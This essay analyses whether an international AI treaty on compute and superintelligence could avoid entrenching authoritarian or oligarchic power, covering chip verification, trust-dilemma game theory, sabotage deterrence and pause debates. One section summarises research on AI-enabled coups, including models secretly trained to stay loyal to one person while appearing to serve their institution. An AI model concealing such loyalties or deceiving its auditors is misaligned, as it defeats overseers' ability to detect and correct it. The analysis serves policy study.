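# Can an AI treaty avoid entrenching authoritarian or oligarchic power? Arguments, proposed safeguards and evidence

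## What an AI treaty would control and how power could become entrenched

An AI treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits or jointly governs the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). None exists yet. Several drafts would include the United States, China and other states, and they differ mainly in how much they forbid. Some would halt work on the most capable AI, possibly for decades, while others would allow it to continue under shared rules. Any of them would need people to monitor data centres and act when a party cheats, and this need is the source of the dispute about power. Supporters think governments that distrust one another will insist on limits that apply to everybody. Critics think enforcement could leave one government, or a small group of states and companies, in lasting control.

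### Why states would consider one

The main worry behind the strictest treaty drafts is superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Modern AI models get their behaviour from a training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, not from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how a model will behave in a situation unlike its training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, argues that a superintelligence built this way could permanently disempower humanity or wipe it out. Experts disagree about how likely that is. In a 2023 survey that the draft cites, 38% of the researchers who answered put the chance of an extremely bad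 outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Governments also have other reasons for a treaty, including the risks of AI-assisted biological weapons and AI that weakens nuclear deterrence.

A state that holds back alone still faces these dangers from other countries' AI, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that it also weakens its own industry. Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might buy a couple of years. These are rough figures from 2025, but they show why states have little incentive to pause unless others do too.

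Diplomacy has gone nowhere near this far, and the two steps the US and China took in 2026 do not limit what anyone may build. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold regular talks and open a channel for serious incidents. The White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not mean the talks are specifically about superintelligence. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, President Trump and President Xi agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

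### What a treaty could control

Advanced chips are the easiest target for a treaty because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the necessary lithography machines, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory. Under a treaty, inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and track them to data centres, which they could register, visit and, if necessary, switch off.

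A treaty could also cap the size of training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Such a cap would become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. They would therefore also restrict some research, which they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do.

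The remaining target is deployment, the use of a finished model. Under rules that Baker and colleagues give as examples, a developer might have to test whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely, or a state might have to share access to its best model with other countries. Controls on research and deployment give officials more private information than controls on chips do, because they cover what people study, write and ask, while chip controls fall mostly on a handful of factories.

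### How to count compute

Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI. Since chips differ, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI notes that the conversion is approximate because chips also differ in memory and software.

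H100-equivalents measure how fast a group of chips can compute, while limits on a training run usually refer to the total computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four would ban training above a specific figure. These figures range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues proposed the lowest, and would also require approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP upwards. Their ban would already rule out training a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

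The number of chips determines how long a given amount of computation takes. An H100 running at half its peak performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 16 H100s outside monitored sites, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those 16 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 would need little more than a day.

### How verification works

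Verification lets one party check that another is keeping the agreement without having to trust it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into monitoring the chips that inspectors already know about, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones.

For known chips, a state would declare what its data centres have been doing and inspectors would test the declaration. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to test it. The chips could keep logs. Separate devices could copy the traffic between chips, or measure the chips' electricity use to check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. Inspectors could repeat part of a declared computation and compare the results. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage would provide another check without new technology. The technical methods are less mature, and a determined state could probably evade them until engineers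 have built prototypes and tested them against attacks.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now and compares it with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites, but physical inspection takes many people and cannot be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a cheaper option, timing a chip's replies to trusted servers. A fast reply shows that the chip is near the server.

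Hidden chips are harder to monitor. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. At a site with 1,000, the coolers look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and an installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. They also estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips have no traceable owner.

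Restrictions on research are even harder to check with photographs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review the methods and data used in monitored training runs, but acknowledges that a violator might use a small secret data centre instead.

A treaty may have to give inspectors more power over time because the amount of compute that is dangerous is shrinking. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a result that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today will take about 120 in four years, roughly one container's worth. Inspectors would then have to leave more compute unmonitored or search many more buildings. Baker and colleagues prefer to leave anything below thousands of chips alone, partly to limit government overreach. They also warn that verification can centralise information and power, especially where one device both detects a violation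 and blocks it. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Entrenchment, and three places where it could happen

Entrenchment here means a concentration of power that the people subject to it can no longer reverse through elections, courts, competition, revolt or outside pressure. It can be authoritarian, where the public cannot remove a leader or party and courts cannot restrain them, or oligarchic, where a small group of states, companies or officials holds control.

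Power can be concentrated without being entrenched under this definition. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI puts Google's share at about a quarter of the world total. But a legislature can still regulate these companies, a court can still break them up, and a rival with enough money can still buy chips.

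Power could become entrenched even while elections continue. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a possible American future in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025. People still vote, but parties choose their candidates with biased AI tools from large technology companies, and the candidates compete to offer the best state handouts to a population without jobs. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and voters no longer have a say in those decisions.

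A treaty could help entrench power in three ways. A signatory government could turn its new powers of surveillance and licensing against its own citizens. A group of founding states could set the rules for weaker members and for countries that never joined. Companies that hold licences could use the rules to keep newcomers out.

A safeguard against one kind of entrenchment may do nothing to prevent others. In a hypothetical treaty, two large states, North and South, and forty small ones agree to register all data centres and license the companies that run them. The drafters fear that North will capture the inspectorate, so they give North and South each a veto over any order to close a site. This prevents either from using the inspectors against the other, but the forty small states have no veto and must accept whatever the two agree on. South's interior ministry uses the register to find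 the data centre that hosts an opposition newspaper, then cuts off its electricity under domestic law. The four companies licensed when the treaty was signed sit on the committee that decides whether to license a fifth.

### The world without a treaty

Even a treaty with these faults might be safer than none, because a company or a government could also use AI to seize power where no treaty exists. Scher and colleagues, defending their own draft treaty, admit that it opens some paths to authoritarian abuse. They consider the present course far worse because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control. They do not estimate the size of either risk. Their comparison also depends on superintelligence arriving fairly soon and obeying its owners. If progress stalled, the danger without a treaty would shrink,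 but a treaty's inspectors and licensing offices would already be in place.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the fullest account of that danger. Even dictators depend on soldiers who can refuse to fire, officials who can resign and workers who can strike. Replacing these people with robots and software would remove that restraint if the designers made one person's orders final, even if they did not intend a coup. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military in a crisis hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first. A coup would not require automating the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

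Developers could also hide the loyalty by training a model to serve one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. A chief executive who had replaced most researchers with obedient AI could have the hidden loyalty put into the next model, use that model to build its successor, and so on until an army bought one of the descendants. Researchers have built small demonstrations of models with concealed goals. In April 2025, Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. This part of the argument therefore depends on concealment improving faster than auditing, which Forethought does not treat as certain.

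One project could also get far ahead of all others. Once AI can do AI research, the first project to use it that way improves its models faster, and the better models speed up the research again. A lead of a few months could then become an enormous gap in ability. The leader might widen the gap by buying up chips, sabotaging rivals or lobbying for restrictions on them. If access to the models also narrowed to a few executives or officials, they alone would control AI with superhuman skill in hacking and weapons design. They could take over a military's automated systems, or build their own force without any workers who might raise the alarm.

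Hadshar thinks people could lose power without a coup. They have leverage today because others need their labour and governments need their taxes. If AI does the work and the AI industry pays the taxes, she told Qureshi, governments have less reason to listen to them, much as in some oil-rich autocracies. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, includes one in which a handful of companies end up controlling AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

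Past tyrannies, including Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, eventually fell. Forethought argues that one built on AI might not, because the ruler could replace even close allies with loyal AI systems, leaving nobody to defect. Those systems could also keep pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future.

No AI-enabled coup has occurred, so these arguments describe possible mechanisms, and no one has measured how often they operate. The chip figures are stronger evidence, but they are mixed. Chip ownership is concentrated and becoming more so, yet two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, and so still depend on them.

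A treaty would reduce some of these dangers more than others. A cap on training runs would most directly reduce the risk of a runaway lead. It would do much less to stop a president from using existing models in the police or the army, since even the strict draft by Scher and colleagues allows today's AI to stay in use. A treaty that moved all advanced development into one joint project could itself concentrate power. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI work unless other risks make it necessary.

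## Why rival states might check one another under a treaty

An AI treaty between the United States and China would not require the two governments to trust each other. Supporters base their argument on that distrust, which explains fairly well how the rivals might restrain each other but gives much less reason to think a treaty would protect the people they govern.

### From distrust to mutual inspection

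Suppose China announced that it had stopped training its most capable models. American officials would suspect that the work had moved to a secret site, and Chinese officials would suspect the same of an American announcement. Each government would therefore demand to inspect the other's data centres, and would open its own only in return for the same access. If the inspections worked, neither could build a decisive lead before the other noticed. The inspectors would learn where each country keeps its chips and what it runs on them, so neither government would accept an inspectorate that its rival controlled. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites on similar terms late in the Cold War.

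Each step can fail. A government far ahead in AI may refuse inspection or demand more access than it gives. Cheating can go undetected if it takes only a shipping container's worth of chips, too few for satellites to spot. A body that neither superpower controls alone could still serve both at everyone else's expense.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat it as an open question whether governments would accept this much monitoring and whether inspectors could verify a ban. They also expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

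### The trust dilemma

Inspectors need to be better if either government would want to cheat even when it believed the other was complying. Such a government is much harder to hold to an agreement than one that would happily comply.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the US and China are closer to the second case. The view that the US should race to build superintelligence before China rests on two main assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. The paper grants both assumptions without defending them, and argues that anyone who accepts them should be afraid of racing.

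One reason is the risk of war, since a country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a motive to attack while it still can. It might use cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres, perhaps hoping to keep them limited. The country in the lead could avoid an attack if its rival didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and a huge data centre is hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, which implies a race so close that neither side could take time for safety.

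Another danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers. Such an advantage would come from a sudden jump in the system's abilities, which would leave its makers little time to work out how to control it.

Katzke and Futerman also claim that a race concentrates power at home. Whichever company, project leader or security agency controlled the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the US that the US had over other countries. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. Racing increases the danger because the developers would work fast, in secret and without public input. A country that raced to save democracy from China could lose it anyway. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the US.

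I find this last danger convincing as a warning to citizens, but I am less sure it would deter the people who decide whether to race. A president who expected to control the system might see the extra power as a reason to race. Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single actor that wants to survive, so their model leaves out conflicts between a leader's interests and the country's. The case for restraint then has to rest mostly on the risks of war and loss of control, which threaten leaders too.

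If those risks are large enough, each government prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but would rather race than be left behind. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

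### A worked game

Some invented numbers show how much trust the two governments would need. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the chance, in A's estimation, that B holds back. A's expected payoffs are:

- Holding back: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- Racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

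Holding back is better if 4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3, where p is the probability that the rival complies. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to comply will race, even though it would much prefer that nobody did.

Now add inspectors who catch a lone cheat 80% of the time, early enough to return both sides to the payoff of 2. Racing alone is now worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, and holding back alone is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. A's expected payoffs become:

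- Holding back: 4p + 1.6(1 − p) = 2.4p + 1.6
- Racing: 2.2p + 2(1 − p) = 0.2p + 2

Holding back is better if 2.2p > 0.4, so the threshold falls to about 0.18. Most of the improvement comes from protecting the side that complies. If inspection only raised the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1.6, the threshold would fall to 0.29. If it only cut the payoff for cheating from 3 to 2.2, the threshold would stay above 0.5.

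For any detection rate q, the threshold is 2(1 − q)/(3 − q). Inspectors who catch only half of all cheats still lower it to 0.4. This fits Katzke and Futerman's more general claim that verification can be far from perfect, because the trust required falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive relative to mutual racing. Their example values mutual restraint at 10 and mutual racing at 1. Their text implies values of 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone, though their printed table swaps the two. With the values in the text, a government needs to believe only that the chance of its rival complying is slightly above one in nine, even without inspectors.

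Nobody has measured the real payoffs, and other models assume payoffs that favour cooperation less. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026) starts with the same game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In this first version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, yet both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first only increases the pressure to compete. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

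Inspection can help in a prisoner's dilemma too. If the payoff for racing alone in the worked game rises from 3 to 5, no level of trust makes holding back worthwhile without inspectors. With a detection rate of q, racing alone against a compliant rival is worth 5 − 3q. Once q exceeds one third, this is less than the 4 from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. At 80% detection, the trust threshold is 0.22, hardly worse than before. So if inspectors are reasonably good, it may not matter much which game the two countries are in.

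Inspections also have to be quick. The calculation assumes that a state caught cheating loses its lead, but the state will keep that lead if inspectors find its secret data centre only after it has finished training the decisive model.

### What each side believes about the other

A government can race to build superintelligence even when it knows that doing so might kill everyone. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American officials think they have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they wait, they see a 20% chance that China builds one, which they consider just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If inspections convinced the same officials that the chance of China building one was only 5%, waiting would be the safer choice.

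Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they think some American companies have an interest in exaggerating the threat. American policy is not consistent with an all-out race either, since Washington has loosened chip controls enough to let Nvidia's H200 go to China under certain conditions. But China could start racing if it came to believe, even mistakenly, that America was, so an early round of inspections might be useful just for correcting each side's beliefs about the other.

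Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance often exposes military secrets as well. The problem is worst when a technology has civilian and military uses that look alike and is spread throughout the economy. AI in general has both features, and Katzke and Futerman concede that a treaty covering all of it would probably fail.

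They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence. Building it would take the largest data centres, which countries could keep separate from the chips that run their military systems. The economy would not yet depend on superintelligence, because it would not exist. I think this is right for now, but they acknowledge that it could change if developers learned to split training across many sites or needed much less compute. Inspectors would then also have to look inside ordinary data centres, where they would see more secrets.

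### Deterrence by sabotage

When inspection reveals a breach, somebody has to respond. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty would need little enforcement once leaders understood the dangers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect countries to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. They point out that armies want the same abilities, such as hacking, that are meant to trigger a pause.

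Hendrycks and colleagues' alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attacker can expect a devastating reply. Under MAIM, states would deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Spies would first find out what a rival was doing. Hackers or insiders could then corrupt a training run so that the model turned out badly. If this failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and in the extreme case bomb it, though Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. Burying the data centre would not prevent sabotage, because construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime.

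Hendrycks and colleagues think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, already describes the situation between AI superpowers without a treaty. MAIM could still help produce a treaty, because a country that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors confirm that its data centres are only serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day read code on site and report only whether it complied, which would reduce the risk of exposing military secrets. They also propose a joint off-switch. Plan A, a proposed agreement between the US and China, would build a similar vulnerability into the treaty through mutually assured compute destruction, under which each side could disable the other's AI data centres if the agreement broke down.

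MAIM could stop one great power from dominating the others, but it offers smaller countries little protection. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep large numbers of chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, so that decisions stay with "more responsible states". A small country with few chips and no serious means of sabotage could neither join the race nor threaten those in it, so it would have to hope that the countries with these capabilities used them well.

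### Can states see enough to deter each other?

Sabotage deters only if states can tell when to use it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in the magazine AI Frontiers, argues that they often can't. Chips and data centres are visible but can be a poor guide to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, which it had built with much less infrastructure than American developers used. A future breakthrough might come too fast for intelligence agencies to notice and leaders to react. Rivals would also have to watch at least a dozen American companies working on frontier models, some of them across several sites.

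If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, US spies might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and the US would sabotage a harmless project. They might also miss a new model design and let China reach superintelligence first. Missing a real bid could be irreversible, so frightened leaders would be tempted to risk attacking a harmless project. Each side would know the other was thinking this way, which would give both a reason to strike early.

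False alarms do much less damage when they end an agreement than when they trigger an attack. Suppose that in the original worked game with 80% detection, inspectors also wrongly report cheating in 10% of cases where both sides comply, and both then go back to racing. The value of mutual restraint falls from 4 to 3.8, and the threshold rises only from 0.18 to 0.20. Under MAIM, the same mistake could lead to an attack on a nuclear power. This seems to me the best reason to prefer agreed inspections to spying. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly expect that limited verification and enforcement would not make military escalation more likely if both sides have accepted them.

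Spying also favours closed societies. AI Frontiers notes that Chinese agencies face fewer restrictions on domestic surveillance, while security at American AI companies is lax. An American government that relied on secrecy to close this gap would have to watch its own researchers more closely. Equal inspection rights would reduce the pressure to do so by giving Americans access to Chinese laboratories that spies could not easily get.

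Even a government with good intelligence might not carry out its threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that there is no obvious point at which to attack, and that a country that reached superintelligence first could prevent the strike. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either government starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, and note that the US was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

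### Restraint and reassurance

Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The proposal, which Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium, assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country will gain total dominance at a single moment. On that assumption, the more likely dangers are separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen.

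The promises would come with public assurances and cooperation against threats that both countries fear. Mazarr also wants the US to gather much better intelligence on AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important part is resilience, which includes stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery and protection for data centres. In Mazarr's reading, peace during the Cold War depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. MAIM gets this backwards by making the first strike part of the system.

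Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. His suggestions for protecting AI infrastructure from attack include hiding and dispersing it, which might also keep inspectors from finding it. A treaty could get around this by having each side declare its sites to inspectors and protect them by other means, but then the rival would have a list of targets.

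If Mazarr is right that AI will not give anyone a sudden, decisive advantage, one of the assumptions behind Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma argument fails. Racing would be less frightening, and a government might reasonably prefer to keep building AI and protect itself. A strict treaty and the powers that came with it would then be harder to justify.

### What players did in simulated races

Models leave out panic, politics and misunderstanding. Simulation games include some of this because people play the decision-makers. In Intelligence Rising, a four-to-five-hour tabletop game, players act for governments such as the US and China and for developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) examines a series of these games. According to Katzke and Futerman, who cite an earlier version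 of the study, states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

According to the study, states outside the leader's alliance had no agreement protecting their independence after the leader deployed its AI, so they could see deployment as a threat to their existence. A treaty that only counted chips would not remove that fear. The treaty would also need to specify what happens to the countries that come second.

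Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) that who holds power in the US tends to be one of the biggest variables. This is a problem for any model that gives the United States one fixed set of payoffs, because an election could change them. A Chinese government deciding whether to accept inspection would have to consider the next American president as well as the current one.

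RAND has run a larger programme of two-hour crisis games. Rich Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios over about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots, in which participants played advisers to the American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI roughly as capable as skilled humans across most cognitive work) within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for help.

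The participants split much as the trust dilemma would predict. Those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China, while those most worried about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up American development. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

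That last result supports the claim that a race concentrates power at home, but only modestly, because the advisers were reacting to a crisis the designers had written and nothing they did had real consequences. They also advised only the American side, so the exercise can't show whether Beijing would have accepted the offer, though it can show how Americans might argue themselves into or out of cooperation.

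### The players are governments

Better inspectors would not fix a more basic limit of the worked game, which is that its players, A and B, are governments. If both comply with the treaty, each gets 4, whether A keeps its register of AI users locked away or gives it to the secret police. B has little reason to object if A hands it over, because persecuting dissidents does not bring A any closer to superintelligence.

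A treaty might become more stable if governments valued the extra control. Suppose the licensing and monitoring powers that come with a working treaty give each government one more point of value, so that mutual restraint is worth 5 instead of 4. Without inspectors, A now holds back if 5p > p + 2, and the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2. In this version, the powers that harm citizens help their rulers keep the peace. Each government might also prefer not to complain about the other's abuses, in case the other complained about its own.

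For the payoffs to reflect the harm, someone inside the country must be able to penalize the government for it. A court that could strike down the surveillance, or voters who could remove the people responsible, might make the extra control not worth pursuing. But a country must already have these protections when it joins the treaty, because mutual distrust between Washington and Beijing doesn't create them.

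Foreign inspectors could still help if a faction inside A's government tried to train a powerful model in secret and make it loyal to one leader. The faction would need a lot of compute, and inspectors looking for treaty violations might find it. They would have much less reason to investigate a police force using an existing model that the treaty allowed. Inspectors would also report any findings to the treaty body or to B, so A's own legislature and courts might never hear about them unless the treaty required the inspectors to publish them.

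## Why enforcement could create lasting authoritarian or oligarchic rule

Some critics of an AI treaty think enforcing it would leave citizens unprotected and, worse, create powers that nobody could later take back. Inspectors might have to police smaller and smaller computers. A worldwide regime might leave no free country outside it. The governments in charge might agree to keep the controls and drop the protections for citizens. Even if they kept the protections, the treaty's limits might protect whichever states and companies were ahead when it began.

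Much of this case took shape in an online debate about pausing AI that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted in September 2023. According to Scott Alexander's review of the debate, *Pause For Thought* (2023), everyone involved, including the critics of a pause, thought AI was dangerous, though they disagreed widely about how dangerous.

### Policing ever smaller computers

Matthew Barnett, who took part in the debate, doubted that governments could keep a pause short. Alexander lists some of Barnett's precedents, including a temporary moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests that became permanent. Barnett also pointed to Germany, which suspended nuclear power for a planned three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident and later phased it out. AI might be even harder to unpause, because the main worry is that a model could hide its intentions, and nobody knows how to prove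 that it isn't. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, which would give governments another reason to wait.

A lasting ban gets harder to enforce every year. Barnett imagined an international ban on chip technology that makes computing eleven times as expensive. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so hardware progress alone could cancel that increase within a decade. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given result, to a third each year by the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. If both trends continued, the cost of that result would fall about fourfold a year, cancelling the increase in under two years.

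If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, fewer than two H100s could do in eight years what takes 10,000 today. Two H100s cost roughly $60,000 in 2025. To enforce a ban on everyone, a government would have to inspect offices and universities, and eventually homes. Alexander extrapolates the trend to the point where people can train a dangerous model on a laptop, and governments must either restrict ordinary computers or give up on the ban.

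Inspectors enforcing controls on AI chips would need to know more about how people use them than inspectors guarding uranium do. Supporters of chip controls sometimes compare the two, since few people find uranium controls oppressive. Uranium has only two main large-scale uses, bombs and electricity, and officials can guard the fuel without monitoring what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips, like electricity, have many uses. The same chip can train a banned model, run a hospital's software or help answer somebody's questions about a divorce, and an inspector has to know something about what it is doing to tell these apart. Engineers are working on checks that reveal as little as possible, but mostly for large data centres and not for millions of small machines.

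Alexander expects governments to give up long before this, because people who dislike AI enough to support a ban would turn against it once it interfered with their laptops and gaming computers. An online forecasting tool that Alexander tried in 2023 predicted a singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world, in 2040. Severely restricting everyone's computing power moved the predicted date only to 2070. On this view, a strict ban would collapse after a few decades without creating a police state.

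Alexander also argued that a ban doesn't require a police state, since California has more or less banned building houses without one, which people a century ago would have thought impossible. Barnett replied that zoning did bring an intrusive expansion of government power after the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1926. A ban on AI would also have to be stricter, because it couldn't allow exceptions. A dangerous AI trained in Switzerland would be a problem for California, whereas a house built there is not.

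The spread of surveillance depends on how many exceptions governments will accept. If they only want to slow the largest projects, they could write a fixed floor into the treaty, perhaps 100 H100-equivalents, and never inspect anything smaller, including laptops. They could let the treaty lapse once computers below the floor became dangerous. This would give them some years of delay.

Many of the people who most want a treaty could not accept that bargain. David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium, wrote in the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) that a single misaligned superintelligence, once loose, would almost certainly destroy the world. Anyone who believes this has a reason to lower the floor each time algorithms improve. Restricting research would keep the floor safe for longer, but would also require monitoring scientists. The argument about scope is therefore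 strongest against an indefinite ban with no exceptions, and fairly weak against one with a fixed floor and an end date.

### A world with no outside

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that surveillance alone may not make a tyranny last. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) is about totalitarian governments, which try to remake human behaviour and control almost every part of life. Hitler lost power only because he lost a war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems were most secure while millions starved. Reform came later, when conditions were better, from successors such as Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev, who were less willing to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

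Caplan thinks these successors changed course largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to travel and see this for themselves. A regime could limit this exposure by sealing itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind other countries and eventually risk conquest.

A totalitarian world government could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. A world divided among a few totalitarian states might be nearly as stable. Caplan takes this case from Orwell's *1984*, in which three such states are always at war. None of them makes the others look bad, and having enemies helps each keep its people loyal.

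The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses a broader term, the singleton, for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxation. In a divided world, competitors may overtake a badly run country, other states may invade it, and some of its people may leave. Foreign technology may also reach it, and successful societies abroad may inspire its reformers. A bad singleton would face none of these outside pressures. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* likewise objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet".

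Bostrom leaves open the possibility that a singleton could be good. It could be a democratic republic containing many different societies, and it could prevent arms races and stop one state or small group from using superintelligence to take everything for itself. A singleton that countries created in advance might share the benefits more fairly than one created by the winner of a race.

In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one better than today's arrangements do. Caplan replied that any world government would start out democratic, and that the danger lay in what it might become once no free country remained outside it. He also doubted that any country could keep a breakthrough in AI to itself long enough to subjugate the rest. Forethought's account of a runaway lead makes that harder to take for granted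 now. If Caplan was wrong, one country could subjugate the rest without any treaty, and no free country would remain outside its rule.

An AI inspectorate would fall far short of a singleton. It could not tax anyone or move a border, and its members could withdraw. They would also remain separate countries, and people in one could still envy the living standards and liberties of another. But every country might end up enforcing the same AI rules. Dissidents could not then move a forbidden AI service abroad, and no state could show by example that looser rules worked better.

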